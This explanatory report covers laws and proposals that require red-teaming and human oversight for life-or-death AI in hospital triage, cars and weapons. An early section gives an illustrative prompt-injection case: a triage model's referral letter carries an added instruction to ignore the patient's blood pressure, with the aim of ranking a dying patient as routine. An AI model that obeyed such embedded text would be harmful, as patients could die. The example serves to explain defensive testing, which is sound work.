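# Mandatory Automated Red-Teaming and Human Oversight for Life-or-Death AI Systems

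## What the two requirements are and why they are proposed together

Hospitals, carmakers and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions that can kill people. A life-or-death system is an AI system whose error, or whose correct action, can directly lead to a death. The definition includes correct actions because a weapon can kill someone when it works as intended. Some laws, and many more proposals, set two requirements for such systems. The first is red-teaming, in which testers must attack the system before it is used to find out how it fails. Software can do much of this testing. The second is human oversight, which means that a person must be able to overrule or stop the system while it is in use.

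### Red-teaming and its automated form

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or do harm, to find its weaknesses before it is used. Ordinary tests mostly check that a product does its job under the conditions its engineers expect, while a red team looks for other conditions. With an air-defence weapon, the team might jam the radio link or feed the weapon false position signals, and watch what it aims at.

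In automated red-teaming, software generates attacks or test scenarios, runs them and scores the results. For a self-driving car, the software might put a simulated pedestrian behind a parked van, vary her walking speed and the lighting over thousands of runs, and log every run in which the car hits her. For systems built on language models, *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on commercial and open red-teaming services, provides useful terms. The attack objective is the violation the attacker wants to cause, the attack surface is the input the attacker can reach, and the payload is what the attacker puts there. Suppose a hospital's AI reads referral letters and ranks patients by urgency. The objective could be to get a dying patient ranked as routine, the surface would be the letter, and the payload would be an added instruction to ignore the patient's blood pressure. The attacking software sends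 the letter and reads the ranking. If the attack fails, the software can use the response to write a better instruction.

Something has to decide whether each run counts as a failure. That is the judge, usually a second model or a simple program. The attack success rate is then a plain fraction:

attack success rate = attacks that the judge counts as successful ÷ all attacks tried

The attack success rate does not measure how often a system fails in ordinary use, because the attacks are not a sample of ordinary use. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, add that the judge used to score responses only approximates the standard people care about, often poorly. Some judges only search the response for a particular string of words.

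The case for automation is mostly that it saves labour. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), manual exercises need skilled people and a lot of time to plan and run, and they cannot keep up with systems that change quickly, whereas software can attack continuously and at scale. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, accept that software can take over a large share of the testing, but they think the practice has narrowed to finding flaws in models. Automated testing with hostile letters would not cover whether the hospital needs AI for this job at all, or whether nurses will come to rely on it too heavily, and a proper red team would ask both questions.

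### Where the person stands

Human oversight covers arrangements that let people understand, overrule or stop a system. Writers on the subject usually sort these arrangements by where the person stands relative to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting.

A human is in the loop when the system cannot take the consequential step until a person approves it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes the SGR-1, a sentry robot that South Korea installed for testing along its border with North Korea in 2010. The robot uses heat and motion sensors to detect people and sends a warning to a command centre, where soldiers decide whether it fires. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when a car steers itself and the driver watches the road, ready to take the wheel. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and no one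 can intervene in time. For example, a heart implant can sense a lethal rhythm and deliver a shock within seconds, before a doctor could step in.

Real machines fit these categories less neatly. C-RAM is a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A US Army publication described an operator who certifies each target, which sounds like a human in the loop. The military analyst P. W. Singer described the same operator as having only a veto, about half a second to use it, and little inclination to overrule the machine, which would put the operator on the loop at best. The SGR-1 reportedly also had an automatic mode in which the robot could make the decision itself, so the person's position depended on a setting. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was nominally on the loop but the supervision was too limited to matter. That approach seems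 right outside warfare too, because how long the person has to act and what they can see matter more than the label.

### Where the two ideas came from

The red in red-teaming comes from Kriegsspiel, a Prussian tabletop war game dating from 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. Majumdar and colleagues trace the colours' use into the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as red. By the 1960s the US military was using "red team" as a formal term, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). The National Security Agency applied the practice to computer security in the 1980s by having independent evaluators probe classified systems as an attacker would, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon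 set up formal red teams, largely to argue against prevailing views.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was an early call to apply red-teaming to AI. Regulators became interested after chatbots spread. Andrew Eichen, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explained that red-teaming appeals to regulators because they have no single score to check for a model that can write anything, but they can list the outcomes that worry the public and have independent testers try to produce them.

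In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an order that put the term "red-teaming" into US policy. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and adds that dedicated teams using adversarial methods most often do this work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* noted that the definition was loose enough for testing to count as red-teaming even if nobody attacked anything. The order still had some effect. By October 2024, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), developers of the most powerful systems had sent the Commerce Department the results of their red-team tests.

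It did much less for life-or-death uses, because most of its provisions exempted military and national security AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, objected in *FLI Response to NIST* (2024) that the exempted uses had some of the greatest potential for catastrophe, and asked the US standards agency to cover them anyway. The objection became moot when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. A later US framework, Executive Order 14409 of 2026, lets developers decline to take part, a gap that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out.

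Human oversight has more varied origins. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person is there to authorise a grave act; and to machine learning, where people label data and correct outputs to train a model. A pilot monitoring an autopilot and an officer approving a strike have quite different jobs, and a rule that requires only "a human in the loop" doesn't specify which of the two it requires.

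Doubts about this arrangement arose soon after it began. In 1980 the US Navy first fitted a ship with Phalanx, a gun that finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when they have to intervene. By the time *Losing Humanity* was published, US Air Force planners were writing about people moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

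The terms in *Losing Humanity* came into common use, but the Pentagon chose different ones for Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) explains that the directive calls a weapon with a human on the loop a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" and includes such weapons in its broader term "autonomous weapon system". In the sense now common in US policy, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if someone is watching it the whole time.

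### Why proposals pair them

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an AI triage system to sort 100,000 arriving patients a year by urgency. Of these, 1,000 have a condition that kills if missed, and the system misses 50 of them. It therefore catches 95% of the patients who have the condition and misses one for every 2,000 patients who arrive.

Before the hospital switches the system on, a red team can look for the kinds of patient it gets wrong, perhaps people who describe chest pain as indigestion. The provider, the company that developed and sells the system, can then fix that fault. For the faults that nobody found, the hospital relies on a nurse who can overrule the ranking. If the nurse notices and corrects a share *c* (the catch rate) of the system's 50 misses, 50 × (1 − *c*) patients still go untreated.

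This division of labour is close to explicit in European law. Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, human oversight is to deal with risks "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements". Those requirements include risk management, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Engineers call the general strategy defence in depth, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as several layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails the others remain.

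Testing misses things because nobody can list everything that might happen. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is true almost by design of AI agents, programs that choose their own steps towards a goal, because the flexibility that makes them useful also makes their possible failures impossible to list. They conclude that people must supervise such systems while they run. But people miss things too, because some decisions come too fast, or there are too many, for anyone to review. People also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

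The triage example shows how the two weaknesses can line up. The 50 missed patients reach the nurse marked as routine, among tens of thousands who really are. A patient whose symptoms were odd enough to fool the system, and that no tester thought of, may well look unremarkable to a tired nurse. If so, the second safeguard adds much less than it appears to. Having the nurse approve more decisions does not obviously help. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on AI safety research with a companion guide to managing agents, holds that people cannot approve every step once agents carry out long chains of actions. It cites warnings from the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity about approval fatigue, in which users who see enough confirmation prompts begin to click through them. The guide favours human decisions at points chosen according to how risky and reversible the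 action is.

Some people want a human present for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. Senator Slotkin's office (2026) says in its summary of the *AI Guardrails Act* that militaries must keep certain decisions under human control "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making", and the bill would bar the US Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. *Losing Humanity* likewise argued that a machine cannot feel compassion, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an unlawful killing by one. On this view, no test result, however good, would justify removing the person. If the nurse is there to catch errors, a catch rate near zero means the safeguard has failed. That rate may matter far less to someone who wants a person to bear responsibility, although it is hard to see what responsibility amounts to for someone who had no real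 chance of noticing the error.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A headline about "mandatory red-teaming with a human in the loop" could describe several different rules. They might differ in whether they require adversarial testing at all, whether software must do that testing, and whether a person must approve the system's action or only be able to intervene.

The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) would require adversarial testing and human oversight, but not automated testing or human approval of each strike. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the bill in June 2026 to preserve what his office, in *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, called meaningful human judgment. Before the Defense Department could field a weapon that selects and engages targets without supervision, an independent red team would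 have to assess it under realistic conditions, with jamming, false signals and broken communications. A few people with a jammer on a test range could satisfy this requirement. Commanders would have to be able to supervise the use of force, intervene in it or end it, but several of the design rules to that effect apply only "when appropriate given system design". A weapon with a human on the loop, who can intervene but doesn't approve each strike, could therefore pass.

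Biden's order required developers to report red-team results, but its definition of red-teaming did not require automation and described adversarial methods as usual rather than necessary. The AI Act's oversight article mostly requires that people be able to disregard, override or stop a system. It requires confirmation, by two people, only for certain systems that identify individuals from their biometric data, and it allows exceptions even for those.

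Requiring a nurse to approve every ranking is very different in practice from requiring only that a nurse be able to intervene. In the invented hospital, a nurse would have to approve about 274 rankings a day. At two minutes each, this would take about 3,300 hours a year, roughly the working time of two full-time nurses. If the rule required only the ability to intervene, one nurse could watch the screen alongside other duties, but catching the 50 missed patients would depend on whether that nurse happened to recheck patients the system had marked as routine.

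## Which civilian systems are covered and what the law asks of them

The law may require a nurse to approve the triage system's rankings, or require someone to test the system by attacking it before the hospital switches it on, depending on what the system is for, who built it, who uses it, and when it first went on sale. The European Union covers all of these points in one general law, the AI Act. The United States has separate rules for federal agencies, medical devices, insurers and cars, and its newest proposals mostly concern the large general-purpose models on which companies build such systems.

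### How the AI Act sorts systems

The Act places its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems. Classification starts from a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider cannot escape the high-risk class by excluding risky uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its marketing, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding text that went out for consultation in May.

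The hospital is normally the deployer, the body that uses the system, but it can become a provider. If it sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank emergency patients, it changes the chatbot's purpose and takes on a provider's duties, including testing. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, then requires the chatbot's original maker to disclose known failure modes and give the hospital technical access for testing. The maker has neither duty if it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. A hospital that ignored such a notice would still have to test the system, but with little access to its inner workings.

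An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as those for medical devices, lifts and gas appliances. The AI must be the product itself or one of its safety components, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets legal requirements before sale. A safety component need not have safety as its purpose. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, which counts as a safety component if a fault in the AI could produce carbon monoxide. AI that just sets the heating schedule does not count, as long as a failure would cause only discomfort or a higher bill.

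Article 6(2) covers a closed list of uses in Annex III. Many, such as hiring and credit scoring, affect people's rights more than their survival, but the list also includes dispatching ambulances and triaging emergency patients.

Only a handful of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, which include cars and aircraft, some of the machines most likely to kill people. The articles on risk management, robustness and human oversight do not apply directly, and the EU is supposed to write matching requirements into each sector's laws instead. The Omnibus also moved machinery, including factory robots, into Section B, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules that apply by 2 August 2028.

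Article 2 leaves out systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act would therefore cover software that ranks the wounded in a city hospital, but not a version that only army medics use.

### Why adding a reviewer does not change the class

Under the European Commission's draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by having a person sign off on each output. Human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so it has no effect on whether an Annex III use is high-risk. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

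Article 6(3) provides a narrower exemption. It lets a provider take an Annex III system out of the class if the system poses no significant risk and does only limited work: performing a narrow procedural task, polishing something a person has already finished, spotting patterns in past human decisions, or preparing material for someone else's assessment. What the human does can help show that the system's work is that limited. Bauer (2026), who heads a compliance firm, reads the draft as a test of real power in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, an economic model of oversight and liability. On that reading, a reviewer who cannot in fact overturn the output does not take the system out of the class. The draft's general passage is stricter, because under it even a reviewer with full power to overturn the output does not take the system out of the class merely by being there.

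The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, distinguishes high-risk systems from exempt ones. AI that listens to queued emergency calls and flags the life-threatening ones is high-risk, even though a human call-taker decides what to do. A tool that shows a rescue commander casualties' locations and body temperatures can use the exemption, because it supplies facts without ranking anyone. It would presumably lose the exemption if it ranked the casualties. A provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would treat modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

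### Classifying the triage system

The invented hospital's system is high-risk by either route, but the two routes have different start dates.

Point 5(d) of Annex III names emergency patient triage, and the Commission's examples include emergency-department AI that prioritises patients without making a clinical assessment or diagnosis. The hospital's system probably does more, since it infers urgency from symptoms and blood pressure, so it may be a medical device. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that the draft guidelines acknowledge this possibility. EU device law generally requires an outside body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment, in which case Article 6(1) would apply.

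A system that ranks patients would almost certainly not qualify for the exemption, because the ranking is most or all of the decision. The Act also denies the exemption to any system that profiles people, and EU data-protection law defines profiling broadly enough to include automated evaluation of someone's health.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for products under Annex I a year later. The Omnibus postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028 because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. For a system that falls under both annexes, the provider follows the conformity procedure in the product law. A provider unsure which date applies would be wise to work to the earlier one.

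Systems already on the market have much longer to comply. The new duties don't apply to them until their design changes significantly. Whether a system counts as already on the market depends on when the first unit of that type and model was sold, so a provider that sells one copy in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, which may include those used in public hospitals, but a private hospital could run the old design indefinitely. At 50 misses a year, the invented system would miss about 133 patients between December 2027 and August 2030, including any that a nurse then caught.

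The duties could also shrink for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws give equal protection, so that providers can skip the overlapping parts of the AI Act. In December 2025, it also proposed moving medical devices into Section B, alongside cars and aircraft.

### What a high-risk system must satisfy

Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, but the Act does not set the thresholds.

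Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the choice of measure matters a lot. The invented system's 95% counts only patients who have the deadly condition. A useless system that marked everyone as routine would score zero on that measure, yet it would be right about 99% of all arrivals. A hospital that saw only the accuracy for all arrivals might prefer the useless system.

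The same article requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and to withstand outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. It names several kinds of attack, including tampering with training data and inputs designed to make the model err, but does not use the word "red-teaming". A provider could hardly show that the triage system resists hostile referral letters without testing it on some, but the Act lets the provider decide how many to use, how sophisticated they should be, and whether a person or a program writes them. If the system errs because a patient describes chest pain as indigestion, the more loosely worded general duties on risk and error apply, since the patient isn't attacking the system.

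Lawyers and engineers have begun to fill the gap. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's requirements into a checklist that an assessor could verify. For Article 15, the list includes red-teaming, stress tests and deliberately introduced faults. The red-teaming item comes from an auditors' manual and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, so it reflects good practice outside the Act, and a provider could dispute it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions. European standards bodies could settle much of this by writing adversarial tests into the official standards, but delays to those same standards caused the postponement.

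Article 14 is more specific about what the human overseer must be able to do. According to the European Commission, the provider must supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and overrule or stop the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

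Under Article 26, a deployer such as a hospital must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

Neither article sets a catch rate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. The Act mostly requires the conditions for such oversight. Bauer points out that a regulator can see that the hospital assigned and trained someone, but can learn little from this about whether that person could catch an error. The hospital's records might be entirely in order even if the nurse caught none of the 50 missed patients.

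### The model underneath

Article 55 of the AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing, but for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" rather than for life-or-death systems as such. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must document the testing and use it to find and reduce such risks, and an annex gives red-teaming as an example. These duties have applied since August 2025. They do not require that software generate the attacks or that a person supervise each use.

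If the triage system were built on such a model, the model's developer might have tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons, but Article 55 would not require anyone to test whether the triage system mistakes a heart attack for indigestion. The triage system's provider is responsible for that testing, under the articles that do not mention red-teaming.

### American rules for deployed systems

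Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, covers federal agencies' own use of AI. It applies special rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A triage system in a veterans' hospital would probably qualify. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, staff training and human oversight suited to the use. Where practicable, the system must also have a fail-safe. The memorandum does not require adversarial testing or apply to private hospitals. It also exempts national security systems and lets an agency's chief AI officer waive the practices in particular cases.

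The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the main federal regulator of AI that diagnoses or treats patients, which it reviews as a medical device. Most such devices reach the market after the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Since 2023, the law has also required makers of internet-connected devices to have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. FDA guidance recommends penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, and fuzz testing, in which software bombards a device with malformed inputs. Of these civilian rules, this guidance comes closest to calling for automated adversarial testing. But it is only a recommendation, and it covers security, so a device could pass every test and still misdiagnose a patient.

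American device law also treats the human reviewer very differently from the way the Commission's draft does. In 2016 Congress removed from FDA regulation some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. A triage tool that displayed its reasons to the nurse might therefore avoid device review because she could check them, whereas in the EU her presence would not change its class. The American approach makes sense if the nurse checks those reasons, which would be difficult with two minutes per patient.

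Several US states have rules for insurers, whose software can decide whether a patient gets treatment. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified clinician to deny, delay or reduce care as not medically necessary. Texas forbids insurers' reviewers to let an automated system make such a denial, even in part. From July 2026, Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial personally and use independent judgement, a rule intended to prevent rubber-stamping. In the EU, the European Commission's examples place AI that handles private health-insurance claims outside the relevant Annex III category, but include AI that judges eligibility for public healthcare benefits.

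The state laws require human review only for the dangerous answer, which in insurance is a denial. Software may still approve a treatment by itself, which saves a good deal of labour if most requests are approved. The same rule would save little in triage, where the dangerous answer is "routine". Most of the hypothetical hospital's 274 daily arrivals are classed as routine, and a nurse would still have to check all of those. States can also reduce human oversight, as Utah did with a pilot in which an AI issues certain prescriptions without a doctor's visit.

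No federal agency approves a driverless car's software before sale. Carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports and can order a recall afterwards. States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. California requires permits, and a company testing without anyone in the driver's seat must monitor its vehicles and keep a two-way link to a remote operator. The operator may be able to send the car guidance or talk to its passengers, but could rarely prevent a collision a second away.

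### The proposals of late 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), all three would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models, and would arrange for evaluations of those models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended things their models do to third parties. That liability might help someone harmed by an AI agent acting on its own, but it is less clear that it would help a patient whom a hospital's software ranked too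 low.

The White House has taken a voluntary approach. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. California already has a binding law for frontier developers. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

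All of these measures apply to the general model or the company that makes it. None, as described, would require anyone to test the hospital's finished triage system or to check that the nurse can overrule it. Some dangerous systems also contain no frontier model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) describes a tool that hundreds of American hospitals were using in 2017 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in internal tests, but a 2021 study found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and raised many false alarms. The frontier bills would not have covered it because it was a narrow statistical predictor.

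The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Adversarial testing required? | Automation required? | Human role required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law; duties start 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Not by name; systems must resist attack | No | Trained people able to understand, overrule and stop the system |
| EU AI Act, cars, aircraft and machinery | Requirements come through sector laws; machinery by 2 August 2028 | Depends on the sector law | Depends on the sector law | Depends on the sector law |
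| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties since August 2025 | Yes | No | None for individual uses |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Issued April 2025; practices due April 2026 | No; ordinary testing before use | No | Oversight suited to the use |
| FDA device rules | In force | Security testing recommended | Fuzz testing recommended | No general rule; review by a professional can exempt some software |
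| State insurance laws (California, Texas, Arizona) | In force | No | No | A clinician decides denials |
| US driverless-car rules | In force; vary by state | No | No | Remote operator link for driverless testing in California |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposed | Evaluations of models; adversarial methods not reported | None reported | None reported for deployed systems |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; signed September 2026 | None reported; outside auditors | None reported | None reported for deployed systems |
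| California frontier-developer law | In force since January 2026 | No; developers publish their own approach | No | None for deployed systems |

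## What existing and proposed rules ask of weapons

Civilian rules mostly exempt the military, so armed forces write most of the rules for AI weapons themselves. In the United States, Congress adds to the Pentagon's policy through the annual defence act.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 was not yet law in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and the next day The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) still described it as a bill. The table of contents in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on autonomy for uncrewed ships. In June, a Senate committee proposed much broader rules for autonomous weapons in general.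 Negotiators can rewrite or drop what a committee proposes, so whether those rules become law depends on the December text and the remaining votes.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It is department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. The directive sets conditions for building and using autonomous weapons but does not ban them.

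The directive classifies supervised weapons as autonomous, but not semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself towards the tank a gunner picked is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance, whereas a drone that flies to a valley and attacks whatever tanks it finds there is autonomous.

Most US autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before operational use. According to *The NDAA*, a commentary on the defence acts (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the first approval must come from the under secretaries for policy and research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. Any of these officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review for an "urgent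 military need". Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, as are supervised guns such as Phalanx that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attack.

The directive also requires realistic testing. The weapon has to work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and it has to finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended or break it off. After a software change, testers must check that safety features still work, using automated tools where feasible. This process, called regression testing, reruns old tests to see whether the change broke anything, but it does not search for new ways to make the weapon fail.

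The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads this as broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person does not have to approve each shot, but could assess the area and deploy the weapon, which could then operate by itself.

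Suppose a commander checks a stretch of road, sees only enemy vehicles, and sends a drone to circle above it for 30 minutes and attack any armoured vehicle that appears. The commander has exercised judgement once, before launch, and the phrase alone does not require anyone to be watching if a school bus pulls up beside a target in the twentieth minute. The law of war still obliges the commander to take precautions, and the senior reviewers might insist on a video link. But "appropriate" leaves that choice to them, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the standard has never had a clear definition.

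### What Congress has already made law

So far, Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report on how it applies the directive. The 2024 defence act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. Section 1061 of the 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, and it must describe the weapon, explain the waiver and state how long the Pentagon expects the waiver to last.

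Basumallik and colleagues see a gap here, because the department does not have to notify Congress again if a waiver runs past its expected end. An "urgent" exception could last for years after a single notice.

The 2026 act also requires a standard method for assessing the AI models the department uses, due in June 2027, and assessments of major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. That threshold makes sense for office software, but a targeting tool with 300 expert users could fall below it and still contribute to more deaths than a chatbot with 300,000 users.

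In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. Hegseth had written in an AI strategy memo in January that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### The dispute with Anthropic

A contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon brought these questions to public attention. Anthropic supplied its Claude models on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two limits and argued publicly that the best models were not yet reliable enough to run weapons without a person. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain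 risk, a label meant to keep its technology out of defence work. Anthropic went to court.

The published terms of OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon allow use for all lawful purposes, but bar the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. This helps explain why the directive featured prominently in the dispute, as Basumallik and colleagues note. The limit is only as strict as the policy it refers to. The directive allows autonomous weapons that pass review and requires human judgement rather than control, and the department can change it on its own authority.

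One can fairly object both to a private company deciding how an elected government may fight and to leaving the matter to a directive the department writes for itself. Both objections are arguments for a statute, and by mid-June several senators, nearly all Democrats, had proposed one.

### Senator Kelly's bill

Senator Kelly's bill in the U.S. Senate, S. 4682, combines adversarial testing and human oversight more directly than the others. Its central term, "ultimate human responsibility", means that a commander or operator can exercise "informed human agency" over a weapon. That person must be able to understand the setting in which the weapon works, to supervise, interrupt or end its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law and the rules of engagement.

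The bill turns this into six design requirements. All six apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and three have a further qualifier.

| Design requirement | Only "when appropriate given system design"? |
|---|---|
| Operators can supervise the weapon during a mission | Yes |
| Commanders or operators can intervene or end the use of force | Yes |
| Fail-safes allow manual control if the weapon is degraded, jammed, spoofed or under attack | Yes |
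| Operators get enough information about its status and decision logic to keep functional control | No |
| The system keeps records of target data, decision logic and human actions for later review | No |
| The weapon operates in line with law, treaties, rules of engagement and department policy | No |

The extra qualifier covers the requirements that matter most for stopping a weapon in time. A maker could design a drone without a radio link so that nobody could jam it, then argue that supervision during the mission is not appropriate because the drone has no link. The definition of ultimate human responsibility contains the same qualifier, so the drone might meet that definition too.

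It is odd to require compliance with the law only where practicable, but this condition probably does little harm. The Pentagon must follow the law of war anyway, and the bill does not relax that obligation.

The stricter part of the bill covers weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision. The department could field one only after certification by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's office for testing weapons in realistic conditions. Because the bill refers to what a weapon is "capable of", it would arguably cover a sentry gun that has an automatic mode, even if soldiers normally supervise it. A gun that stops working when its supervisor leaves would probably not need certification.

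The director's review must include the independent red-team assessment of how easily an enemy could manipulate the weapon, including through jamming, spoofing (sending false signals to mislead sensors or navigation) and cutting communications. For an air-defence weapon, the assessors might feed its radar a false missile signature while an airliner passes, or cut the communications link just after the operator orders the weapon to stop.

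The bill does not set how many attacks the red team must try or what attack success rate is too high. If 30 of 100 attacks succeeded, the director could still certify the weapon, provided it met the department's existing reliability standards. The red team's task, as the bill describes it, also does not include errors that occur without an attack, such as mistaking a farmer's long-handled tool for a rifle. Those errors would have to be caught under the separate requirement for "secure, safe, and reliable operations."

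Certification also depends on retesting after a significant software update or a change in the operating environment. A weapon developed for the open desert would need new tests before soldiers used it in a city. This may be the hardest provision to carry out, since drone units at war may change their software every week and range tests can take much longer. Commanders would be under pressure to call most updates insignificant. Automated testing could relieve some of that pressure, because a simulator can run thousands of jamming scenarios overnight, but the bill doesn't require it or specify how far simulated results could replace field tests.

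The director would have 18 months to publish standards for testing AI in autonomous weapons, including benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. The duty to certify weapons has no such delay, so the director could be certifying them for up to 18 months before the standards exist.

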